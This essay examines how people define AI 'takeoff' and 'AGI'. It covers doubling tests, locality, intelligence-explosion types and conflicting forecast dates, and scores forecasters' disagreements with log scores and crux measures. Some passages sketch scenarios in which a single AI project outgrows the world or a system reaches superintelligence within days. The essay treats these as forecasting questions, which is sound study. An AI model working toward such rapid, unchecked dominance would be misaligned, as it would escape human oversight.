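The threshold of 1/2 does not depend on the length of the doublings, so it also applies to a doubling in 4,000 years followed by one in 1,000. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in as few as 4,000 years. The same probably happened over a longer period between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The records for that period are sparse. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be very unusual, but perhaps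 not unprecedented.

### What counts as output?

People who agree about "before" may still disagree about "world output". Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. The same purchases then cost 55 percent of their original price. If AI instead makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, they still cost about 50 percent. A statistician who used these prices to measure output would find little difference between the two technologies, even though one is far more powerful.

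Christiano accepts that how people measure output could decide whether takeoff counts as slow or fast. In a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he considers a simple economy in which AI can do the same work as people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output, which raises the total from two to four times human output. In the four years before that, AI output grew from about 1 to 100 percent of human output. With a little growth in human output as well, the total slightly more than doubled over those four years. That four-year doubling came first, so takeoff was slow. If AI output grows by much more than a factor of three each year, takeoff is fast.

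Christiano wrote in this reply that he had raised his probability of fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. But almost all of that probability was on futures close to the boundary, where a small change in how output is counted could turn "fast" into "slow". He thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending on how people value AI research compared with other mental work. The increase therefore does not mean he had come to expect a sudden jump.

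Other futures hardly fit the test. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he would happily predict that no four-year doubling of output would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming and transforming the solar system within days counts as a one-year doubling. He thought this framing did not convey his view.

### One project or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about locality, or whether one AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought no single project would get far ahead, and people call his view "slow takeoff" even though he predicted rapid economic growth. Christiano combines locality with speed in the abstract of his essay. He uses "fast takeoff" to mean a breakthrough within a small group, and contrasts it with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. But his test with the two doublings does not depend on how many groups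 are involved.

A project can also get far ahead without any sudden breakthrough. Suppose two laboratories improve smoothly along the hyperbolic path with a = 1, and one is always three months behind the other. A year before the leader's T, the leader's AI is 1.25 times as capable as its rival's. A month before T, it is four times as capable.

*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* separates these possibilities using four criteria: whether AI changes the world significantly before it reaches some critical level, whether there is an intelligence explosion, whether one project suddenly has far better AI than everyone else combined, and whether one project can get massively ahead by any route. In Yudkowsky's scenario, all of these are true except the first. In Christiano's, AI changes the world significantly before the critical level and there is an intelligence explosion, but no project can get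 massively ahead, suddenly or otherwise. Kokotajlo's scenario differs from Christiano's only in that he thinks one project could get massively ahead without a sudden leap.

Hanson and Christiano are both supposed to believe in "slow takeoff". The comparison lists Hanson's view as probably not involving an intelligence explosion, but leaves open whether his predictions differ from Christiano's. According to the comparison, the disagreement is probably not really about clock time or economic growth.

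### Jumps above a trend

A discontinuity is a jump in progress above the earlier trend. One way to measure the jump is by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. If AI usually gains ten points a year on some test and then gains a hundred points in a week, the jump equals ten years of progress.

A projection depends on which trend people extend. Someone in 1800 who extended the previous century's technological progress would have badly underestimated the next century's, while someone who had noticed that progress had been accelerating for thousands of years might have been less surprised. Some people prefer "gradual" or "incremental" to "continuous" because a steep curve can be mathematically continuous without being gradual.

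This can cause confusion about hyperbolic growth, which counts as fast under some definitions and slow under others. *Modelling Continuous Progress* calls it "continuous, but fast", because the growth rate climbs steeply but never jumps. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, uses hyperbolic growth to explain what *fast* takeoff means. But in Christiano's test, the same growth counts as slow if a is at least 1/2. All three descriptions could apply to the first path in the table above.

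People also measure continuity against things other than time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that AI's general abilities will improve fairly smoothly as computing power, research effort and data increase, without large jumps relative to those inputs. It also says there are strong arguments that AI development might accelerate rapidly. The two claims are compatible. If AI systems did ten years' worth of research in one year, and abilities rose by exactly as much as that research would normally produce, a decade of progress would happen in a year without any jump relative to research effort.

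The choice of measure matters in practice. The same paper argues that developers who can anticipate new abilities can prepare suitable tests and controls beforehand. To anticipate them, developers need to know how quickly the inputs are growing. A team that expected smooth progress per year would be unprepared for the acceleration, even though the paper's assumption was correct.

### What makes progress accelerate

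Some definitions specify what causes the speed. AI progress might accelerate because AI improves AI, but capabilities could also jump around human level without any self-improvement. For example, developers might discover how to build a capable AI when they already have enough chips to run millions of copies. How fast the economy grows afterwards and whether many groups or only a few control the most capable systems are separate questions. These factors affect one another, since a sudden jump makes it easier for one group to get ahead, but none of them determines the others.

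In 2025 the research organisation Forethought divided intelligence explosions into three types according to what AI improves. In the first, AI improves only software. In the second, it also improves chip design, and in the third, it also speeds up chip production. These types could proceed at different speeds, because writing a program takes less time than building a factory. Two people who disagree about "the intelligence explosion" may therefore be thinking of different types.

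Forethought's 2026 paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that a common way of modelling self-improvement treats two very different kinds of explosive growth as one. It focuses on generation time, the time one round of the feedback loop physically takes. Growth can speed up dramatically while the rounds get shorter, but they cannot get shorter forever. This makes it somewhat less likely that growth would follow a curve with a vertical asymptote, like the one hyperbolic growth has at time T. So Y = C/(T − t)^a is useful for comparing definitions, but it may be a poor guide to how a takeoff would end.

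### One future, measured five ways

Suppose world output follows the first path in the table, with a = 1 and T in 2060. Growth is about 3 percent in 2026 and rises to 10 percent in 2050. AI reaches Davidson's starting point, 20 percent of cognitive tasks, in March 2051. It reaches 100 percent, which is also human level, on 1 March 2058.

That same day, one laboratory's AI finds a much better way to learn. Three days later it is more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Using the same chips, it has improved as much on the laboratory's tests as the earlier trend would have predicted for thirty years. Rival laboratories make the same discovery within the week, so no project gets far ahead. Factories and power stations still take time to build, so world output stays on its path until 2059.

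| Measure | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's clock time | Human level to superintelligence takes three days | Fast |
| Christiano's two doublings, read strictly | The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins | Slow |
| Davidson's share of cognitive tasks | 20 to 100 percent takes seven years | Slower than his best guess of three years |
| Locality | Rivals catch up within a week | Not local, so "slow" as people use the word for Hanson's view |
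| Discontinuity | Thirty years of progress in three days | Discontinuous, so "fast" to many people |

People can agree about every event and still classify the takeoff in these different ways. The classifications can also change separately. If the rivals needed two years to catch up, takeoff would be local, but the first three measures could give the same results as before. If a were 1/3 and T were still 2060, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, although the laboratory's three days in March would be the same.

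The table also shows that the most useful definition depends on who is asking. A safety team that wants to test each new system before the next one arrives needs to know about the three days, while the years of rapid growth beginning in the early 2050s matter more to a finance minister. If both asked an adviser whether takeoff will be slow, "yes" would dangerously mislead the safety team.

### Should people stop saying "slow"?

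Christiano's "slow takeoff" includes a four-year doubling of world output, which requires average growth of about 19 percent a year. He says slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world *sooner*, because weaker systems transform the economy before superintelligence arrives. To most people, though, the term suggests something that takes a long time or is still far away.

Yudkowsky objected to this description in the 2021 discussion. He said that in a slow takeoff, AI's effects come sooner relative to superintelligence, but that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect those effects to come later relative to today. They also tend to expect superintelligence later, so he considered it misleading to draw both scenarios with superintelligence arriving on the same date.

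By 2024 some people in the debate wanted to drop the word "slow". They pointed out that a smooth takeoff, the kind usually called slow, may well finish earlier than a sudden one, because AI starts helping with AI research earlier. They worried most that policymakers, who were beginning to hear the term, might conclude that they had decades to prepare.

Some of this confusion comes from mixing up how long takeoff lasts with when it starts. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats these as separate questions, and whether takeoff is continuous as a third. It argues that AGI could arrive soon and still be followed by a slow, continuous takeoff, which would let researchers use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise notes that a forecast of very early AGI may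 be consistent with gradual takeoff. It also separates takeoff from diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. People who expect gradual takeoff usually think the two will happen together, while those who expect rapid takeoff think AI could improve enormously inside laboratories before the economy changes much.

Critics of "slow" and "fast" have suggested several replacements:

- "Smooth" and "sharp" describe the shape of progress and say nothing about its date. But a takeoff can be smooth and still last only a few months, and some people care more about how long they will have than about the shape.
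- "Soft" and "hard" are older terms that many people already know. "Soft" can sound gentle, though, and a soft takeoff could still overwhelm everyone who lives through it.
- "Continuous" and "discontinuous" are more technical. They are also long, so people may not use them in conversation, and the mathematical meaning of "continuous" allows extremely steep growth.

Each pair also forces a complicated forecast into one of two categories. Some people prefer to name two events and say how much time will separate them. For the future described above, the forecast would be "seven years from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them, then three days to superintelligence". This is harder to misunderstand, but it is awkward to repeat, and listeners will probably shorten it to "slow" or "fast" anyway.

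Some people also resist choosing terms for the reaction they produce. If one side picks a term because it makes officials worry more, the other can pick one that makes them worry less, and the vocabulary becomes part of the argument. But whether "slow takeoff" misleads officials is a factual question. Someone could explain Christiano's scenario to two groups of officials, using the term with only one group, then ask both how many years they think they have to prepare.

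## Where does takeoff start, if "AGI" has many definitions?

Saying how many years takeoff will last is clearer than calling it "slow", but only if everyone starts counting at the same point. Most people start from AGI, but they define it in many ways.

Imagine a future with three milestones:

- In 2028, an AI system passes a fixed set of tests, including school maths questions and a typed conversation in which it has to seem human.
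- In 2033, AI can do nearly all non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.
- In 2035, AI is far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

Someone who counts the 2028 system as AGI will say that takeoff lasts seven years, while someone who reserves the word for the 2033 AI will say two, even though both expect the same events. If the date of superintelligence stays fixed, a weaker definition that puts AGI one year earlier makes takeoff one year longer.

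Some definitions could put AGI after superintelligence. METR's *AGI*, a guide to the term by a research organisation that measures AI's abilities, mentions a definition that requires the world economy to grow by 10 percent a year. If firms and factories adapt slowly, growth in this imagined future might not reach 10 percent until 2037, two years after superintelligence, which would make the length of takeoff negative.

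### Competing definitions and their dates

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains that people began using "AGI" in the early 2000s to contrast it with "narrow" AI, which does one thing, such as filtering spam or detecting credit card fraud. Nobody needed to say exactly how general AGI would be, because every existing system was so far from it. Definitions now differ about which humans AI has to match, on how many tasks, and whether physical work counts.

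OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes this to mean that employers would prefer an AI to a human for almost any job. But a lawyer could read "most" as anything over half, which is a much lower bar.

In a 2023 paper, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale that compares AI with people who are skilled at each task. "Competent AGI" matches the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, "expert AGI" matches the 90th percentile, and AI at the top level outperforms everyone. The comparison with skilled people matters because AI can already beat a randomly chosen person at many things, but employers hire people for their skills. Todd notes that a 2025 update of the paper still placed current systems at "emerging AGI", the level below competent.

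Two questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, show how much the definition can change the date. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* is about a single system that can pass several tests, including a Turing test, maths questions from a US university entrance exam and an old Atari game. The other question, copied on a different forecasting site as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system that can assemble a model car and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can also send images and audio.

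The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, uses a much stricter definition. Its 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Definition | Date attached to it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | None in the charter; people disagree about whether AI already meets it |
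| Google DeepMind's "competent AGI" | None; not reached by the 2025 update |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 (median in July 2026) |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 (median in July 2026) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 (median expert, assuming AGI arrives before 2100) |

Different groups made these forecasts, so the definitions don't explain the whole gap between 2028 and 2050. The two Metaculus dates are easier to compare because they come from the same site in the same month. They are about fifty months apart, and most of that gap probably comes from the different tests.

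Readers can also easily attach a date to the wrong definition. Todd reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". According to Toner, Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. Google DeepMind's "competent AGI" level requires less than that, so it may be reached before his date.

In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecasts were October 2027 for weakly general AI and July 2032 for the first general AI system. The median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 42 months, which would put superintelligence in April 2031, fifteen months before the first general AI system. These forecasts may be consistent, because medians from separate questions don't have to add up, and a superintelligent program might be unable to assemble a model car, which the general AI question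 requires. But anyone who used them to estimate the time "from AGI to superintelligence" could get either 42 months or minus fifteen months, depending on which question they used to define AGI.

The two dates have also moved separately. In August 2025, Metaculus's median for weakly general AI was April 2027. By July 2026, the median was sixteen months later. The other median barely changed, and Longterm Wiki recorded it as September 2032 in March 2026. So a headline saying that "AGI" has moved further away could apply mainly to the question about weakly general AI.

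### Is AGI already here?

In February 2026, *AGI is Here* argued that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3, deserved to be called AGI. Its author used four criteria that he thinks he would have given in 2018: AGI should be able to think, plan, achieve goals, and attempt most tasks a human can. He considered it hard to deny that the models met the first three and debatable whether they met the fourth, and called them "minimum viable AGI".

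Todd disagreed. When he wrote, AI was worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to redecorate a bathroom. It often failed at simple web navigation, and people could scam it when it ran a vending machine. He also cited a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty others that scores AI on ten cognitive abilities, where 100 percent is the human level. GPT-5 scored 57 percent, doing well on knowledge and maths but badly on memory and speed.

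We can check whether *AGI is Here* and Todd disagree about the models by comparing what each says the models can do, without using the words "AGI", "general" or "human-level". *AGI is Here* describes giving the models more coding work than its author would expect a junior engineer to handle, and Todd rates them as experts at coding tasks that last several hours. Both think the models are worse than humans at learning from experience and can't make a sandwich.

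They do disagree about why the models fail. *AGI is Here* mostly blames the harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory, and says a few weeks of work and some advances in robotics would let a model make the sandwich. Todd thinks some of the failures come from a lack of raw skill. This disagreement is about facts, and people could test it by improving a model's harness without changing the model.

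However, it meets only half of Chalmers's condition for being part of the original dispute. If the harness turned out not to be the problem, *AGI is Here* might withdraw its claim. But if the harness was the problem, Todd still wouldn't accept that AGI had arrived, because he says nobody has built the right harness yet. So the dispute over whether AGI was here in early 2026 was mostly verbal. The question about harnesses matters more for takeoff, because it affects how much existing models could improve without new training.

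Other people disagree about the same question while using the same definition. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, reports that the policy writer Dean Ball said Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagrees, noting that the model couldn't run a profitable vending machine. Ball may have expected the model to do more than Cotra did, or he may have read the definition's phrase "most economically valuable work" less strictly. Sharing a definition doesn't show which explanation is right, though asking Ball about the vending machine might.

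The argument started again in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can always solve. In March the best AI score had been about 0.5 percent. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

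The ARC Prize Foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. Which score matters more depends on whether "the system" means the model alone or the model with the software built for it. *AGI is Here* and Todd ran into the same problem. Even a perfect score would be better evidence of AGI under some definitions than under others. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns skills outside its training data. Solving unfamiliar puzzles is relevant to that definition, but is weak evidence of whether a system can do most jobs.

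### Using the word as a warning

*AGI is Here* was meant to wake people up and get them to act to reduce the risk of human extinction, and its author admits that he wasn't trying to make a rigorous argument about what counts as AGI. Todd also wants to warn people, but he thinks saying that AGI has arrived does the opposite, because people who hear this and see that life is much the same may conclude that AGI was never a big deal. A reader of *AGI is Here* likewise worried about crying wolf.

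Each side is recommending a way to use the word, which Plunkett and Sundell call a metalinguistic negotiation. They disagree about how listeners will react. As with "slow takeoff", an experiment on two groups of listeners could help settle that, but nobody in this argument cites one.

Toner thinks it would be better to stop using "AGI". She compares the concept to a cloud that looks like a single point from far away. Today's AI is inside the cloud, so it meets some people's definitions and falls well short of others'. If AI had improved evenly at everything, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time, but it is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. The two Metaculus medians, one for a weak definition and one for a stronger one, are fifty months apart, which supports her argument.

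One reader of *AGI is Here* objected that AGI has a perfectly clear definition: a system that can do anything on a computer that a typical person can do. By that reader's standard, a single failure shows that a system is still narrow. Another reader replied that people wouldn't stick to this, because they would be tempted to call a system AGI if it failed at only a few unimportant tasks. The strict definition might work in a contract or a forecasting question, where somebody has to apply it as written, but it probably wouldn't change how most people talk.

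Leaders of AI companies have also criticized the term. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "not a super useful term", and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, calling it "outdated". Gizmodo suspects that the companies are backing away from the term because their technology can't reach AGI. But someone could drop it for that reason or for Toner's, so dropping it is weak evidence about what they expect.

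Toner suggests naming whichever milestone is supposed to change everything, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as a human, or AI that no longer needs people to keep it running. Todd recommends the definitions used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its "automated coder" can replace an AI project's entire software engineering staff. Its "artificial superintelligence" outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

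Toner still finds the term "superintelligence" useful because AI is far enough from it that the details don't matter yet. That may change, and one of Toner's readers thinks misleading definitions have already begun to appear.

### Agreeing on "AGI by 2028"

People who once disagreed about whether AGI was twenty or a hundred years away may now all say it will arrive within a few years. In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the world. She adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean something mild by it, so they seem to expect a longer takeoff than they would under a stronger definition.

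Suppose Ann and Ben both say that AGI will arrive in 2028. Ann means AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists, and she expects superintelligence in 2029. Ben means AI that can write most software. He doesn't expect AI to replace scientists until 2050, and he expects superintelligence in 2060.

| | AGI arrives | Superintelligence arrives | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
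| Ben, using his own definition | 2028 | 2060 | 32 years |
| Ben, using Ann's definition | 2050 | 2060 | 10 years |

If Ann and Ben keep their own definitions, they agree about when AGI will arrive but disagree by 31 years about how long takeoff will last. If Ben adopts Ann's definition, they disagree by 22 years about when AGI will arrive and by nine about how long takeoff will last. In both cases, they disagree by 31 years about when superintelligence will arrive. They agreed about AGI only because they defined it differently, and choosing a single definition just moves part of their disagreement from the length of takeoff to the arrival of AGI.

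Sometimes, though, people who share a short timeline do mean the same thing by "AGI". Suppose Clara agrees with Ann that AI will be able to do all the intellectual work of scientists by 2028, but expects laboratories and factories to slow progress. They agree about what AGI is and when it will arrive, but still make different predictions about takeoff.

Ben and Clara would give different answers to a question Cotra asks. Suppose that in 2028 AI can automate the intellectual work of every scientist and engineer in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, will those fields then make in each calendar year?

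In Cotra's version of a fast takeoff, AI first improves itself for some months, then takes months or less to produce technology that would have taken humans centuries. In her slow version, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She thinks most people who aren't worried about AI would expect it to speed up progress only modestly, or merely keep it from stalling. Clara can give her answer straight away. Ben will first say that he doesn't expect AI to do all that work in 2028, and he and Ann will no longer agree.

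Cotra offers no survey of how many people are like Ben and how many are like Clara. Asking people both how they define AGI and when they expect it would help to find out.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft couldn't drop the word "AGI" as Ann and Ben can, because Microsoft's rights under their contract depended on it.

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The 2019 contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter,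 but refers to "a highly autonomous system" instead of "systems". This difference could matter, because several specialised systems might together do most valuable work even if no single system could.

A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test to the original definition. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the AI also had to generate about $100 billion for early investors. This seems easier to check than "most economically valuable work", though someone would still have had to judge what the systems could earn, because the wording Willison quotes required only the *ability* to generate those profits. Profit is also a poor measure of what AI can do, because competition between companies with equally capable AI could keep profits low.

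Until October 2025, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI alone decide whether it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, according to a press report that OODA Loop summarises, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that AI could reach the benchmark at all. The two sides may have expected different things from AI, read the contract differently, or both. OpenAI also stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

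In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The terms published by OpenAI (2025) also reduced what depended on it:

- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.
- Its exclusive rights would last until AGI.
- Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
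- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

The panel gave the companies a way to settle a dispute, but the experts would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" in the definition meant. In February 2026 the companies said that both the definition and the process were unchanged.

OpenAI and Microsoft removed the clause two months later. Under the amended agreement announced by OpenAI (2026), OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) describes the old clause as one that would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology. But the October terms had already protected Microsoft's access to the models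 through 2032, so Microsoft stood to lose only its exclusivity, its access to research methods and its share of revenue.

A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." In July 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported a further revision in which Microsoft gave up exclusive access, but the April agreement had already ended that exclusivity. Altman and Nadella can still disagree about whether a system is AGI, but the payments now depend on the date and the cap.

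## How can a difference in predictions be measured?

Ruth and Peter gave one date for each event, so their colleague could subtract one date from the other. Most forecasters are less certain and give probabilities instead. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Forecasting Research Institute, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who debate AI policy rely on forecasts but rarely say at the outset what they believe. Once two people have stated their probabilities, anyone can calculate the difference.

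### Scoring two forecasters

Suppose Nora expects AI to transform the world economy within fifteen years, and Felix doubts it. They stop using the word "takeoff" and agree to forecast three events instead. One is that world output doubles within a single year by the end of 2040. Nora gives this a 60 percent chance and Felix gives it 5 percent.

The likelihood ratio is the probability one person gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave it. If output doubles, the ratio is 0.60/0.05, or 12 in Nora's favour. Someone who had thought Nora and Felix equally likely to be right should then consider Nora's view twelve times as likely as Felix's. If output doesn't double, the ratio is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4 in Felix's favour. This ratio is smaller because Nora had given that outcome a 40 percent chance.

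Nobody can know which ratio will apply until 2040, but Nora can already work out how far ahead of Felix she expects to finish. A forecaster's log score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It is zero if she was certain and right, and it gets lower the less likely she thought the outcome was. If Nora gives an event probability p and Felix gives it q, Nora expects her score to exceed his by

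p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the 2040 event, Nora's log score will be ahead by ln 12, or 2.48, if output doubles, and behind by 0.86 if it doesn't. Weighted by her own probabilities, her expected lead is 0.6 × 2.48 − 0.4 × 0.86 = 1.14. Statisticians call this expected gap the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Event | Nora | Felix | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't | Expected gap |
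|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, AI completes most software tasks that take a skilled person a month | 70% | 65% | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.006 |
| By the end of 2030, a laboratory sends its researchers home for three months and its software improves as quickly as before | 40% | 20% | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| By the end of 2040, world output doubles within one year | 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.42 | 1.14 |

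A ratio below 1 favours Felix. He also expects to win, by 0.70 on the last question, because he weights the outcomes by his own probabilities. The expected gap is never negative and is zero only if both people give the same probability, so neither can expect to score better by copying the other's forecast.

Subtracting percentages would miss some large disagreements. Estimates of 55 and 50 percent for an event are about as far apart in percentage points as estimates of 5 and 0.1 percent. But the expected gap is 0.005 for the first pair and 0.15 for the second, about thirty times as large. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 1.1 for the first pair and 50 for the second.

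The gap also determines how much evidence an observer will need. The evidence favours Nora over Felix by ten to one when their total scores differ by ln 10, or about 2.3. If Nora's probabilities are right, reaching that difference takes on average about two independent questions like the one for 2040, 22 like the one for 2030, or 400 like the one for 2027. In practice the questions won't be independent, because Nora and Felix will revise their 2040 forecasts when they see what happens in 2030. An observer can still multiply the likelihood ratios, as long as the ratio for 2040 uses the revised forecasts.

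### Small gaps and late gaps

Suppose Nora says that takeoff will be fast and her friend Iris says it will be slow, but they give the same probabilities for all three events. Their disagreement is probably about definitions. Agreement about additional relevant events would strengthen the evidence for this, but they may have left out an event they disagree about.

They might also agree on the probability of each event but disagree about how the events are connected. Suppose both give a 50 percent chance that AI will do all the work of AI researchers by 2032, and a 50 percent chance that the world economy will grow by 10 percent in some year before 2036. Nora thinks neither will happen without the other, so she gives a 50 percent chance that both will happen. Iris thinks the two events are unrelated, so she gives that a 25 percent chance. The expected gap is zero for each event alone but 0.14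 for both happening. This is a real disagreement about what AI will do to the economy, and a list of separate forecasts would not show it.

Nora and Felix have a substantive dispute, because they disagree greatly about 2040. But someone who compared their forecasts at the start of 2028 would find that they had predicted nearly the same thing, and might conclude that they had been arguing about a word. Their dispute can't be tested soon with these questions, and a large gap on an irrelevant question, such as who will win the next election, would not help to test it.

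### Cruxes and conditional forecasts

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main question. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, developed a method called double crux for finding one that two people share. Each person asks what would change their mind, and they compare answers until they find a shared crux. They then discuss that question instead of the original one, and look for another crux if they still can't agree.

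When Ruth and Peter explained their dates, they found that their double crux was whether a laboratory's software can improve greatly while its supply of chips stays the same. Chalmers's *S′* is similar, but he uses it to find out whether a disagreement is real, while people use a double crux to decide what to investigate next.

Few answers will change someone's mind completely, but conditional forecasts can measure smaller changes. They estimate how likely one event is if another happens. For Nora and Felix, the main question (U) can be whether output doubles by 2040, and the possible crux (C) whether the laboratory manages without its researchers by 2030. Nora puts the chance of output doubling at 90 percent if C happens and 40 percent if it doesn't. Felix puts it at 17 and 2 percent.

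These must be consistent with their other forecasts:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U if not C)

Nora gives C a 40 percent chance, and 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 equals her current estimate of 60 percent. Felix gives C a 20 percent chance, and 0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 2 equals his current estimate of 5 percent. So although both know that the answer will change their estimates, neither can expect to move in a particular direction on average. For the same reason, someone who gives an event a 0.1 percent chance can't, without contradicting themselves, think they are more than 10 percent likely to raise that above 1 percent later.

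A conditional forecast isn't necessarily a claim about causation. Someone might think catastrophe is more likely if the United States regulates AI strictly, because Congress would probably do that only after something alarming had happened. They could still believe the regulation itself would make catastrophe less likely.

### The value of an answer

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, use two measures to compare possible cruxes. The first, value of information (VOI), is how much one person expects to learn about U from the answer to C. If D(p, q) stands for the expected log-score gap, then

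VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

For Nora this is 0.4 × 0.226 + 0.6 × 0.081 = 0.139. The most she could learn from any question is 0.673, which she would gain from being told the answer to U itself. So the laboratory question gives her about 21 percent of the maximum. For Felix the figures are 0.029 out of 0.199, or about 15 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which changes the units but not these percentages.

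A question can be important and still have no value of information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which holds the study's data and code, gives the example of a participant called Eve. She gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and a 15 percent chance that a question about serious cyberattacks would come out positive. She would keep her 3 percent estimate whichever way the question came out, so it had no value to her in forecasting catastrophe.

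The second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), is how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. Let G be the sum of the two expected log-score gaps, Nora's over Felix and Felix's over Nora. Then

VOD = G now − [w × G if C happens + (1 − w) × G if it doesn't]

Here w is a compromise between their probabilities for C. To calculate it, Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the odds. Nora's odds are 2 to 3 and Felix's are 1 to 4, so w is about 29 percent.

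| | Nora's P(U) | Felix's P(U) | Difference | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 5% | 55 points | 1.84 |
| If C happens | 90% | 17% | 73 points | 2.76 |
| If C doesn't happen | 40% | 2% | 38 points | 1.32 |

The average of the last two values of G, using w, is 1.74. The VOD is therefore 0.10, and learning the answer would remove only about 5 percent of the disagreement. Nora and Felix would both learn something but still disagree about what a laboratory's success or failure means for the economy.

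Rosenberg and colleagues describe an opposite case, in which Alice gives extinction a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 40 percent. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so finding out would remove about 99 percent of their disagreement. VOD is negative when two people would interpret the answer so differently that they should expect to disagree more after learning it.

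### Twenty-two forecasters and eight weeks

Rosenberg and colleagues used these measures in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran from April to May 2023 and was about AI risk, not takeoff. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

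The researchers recruited eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, and two were experts in their fields. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

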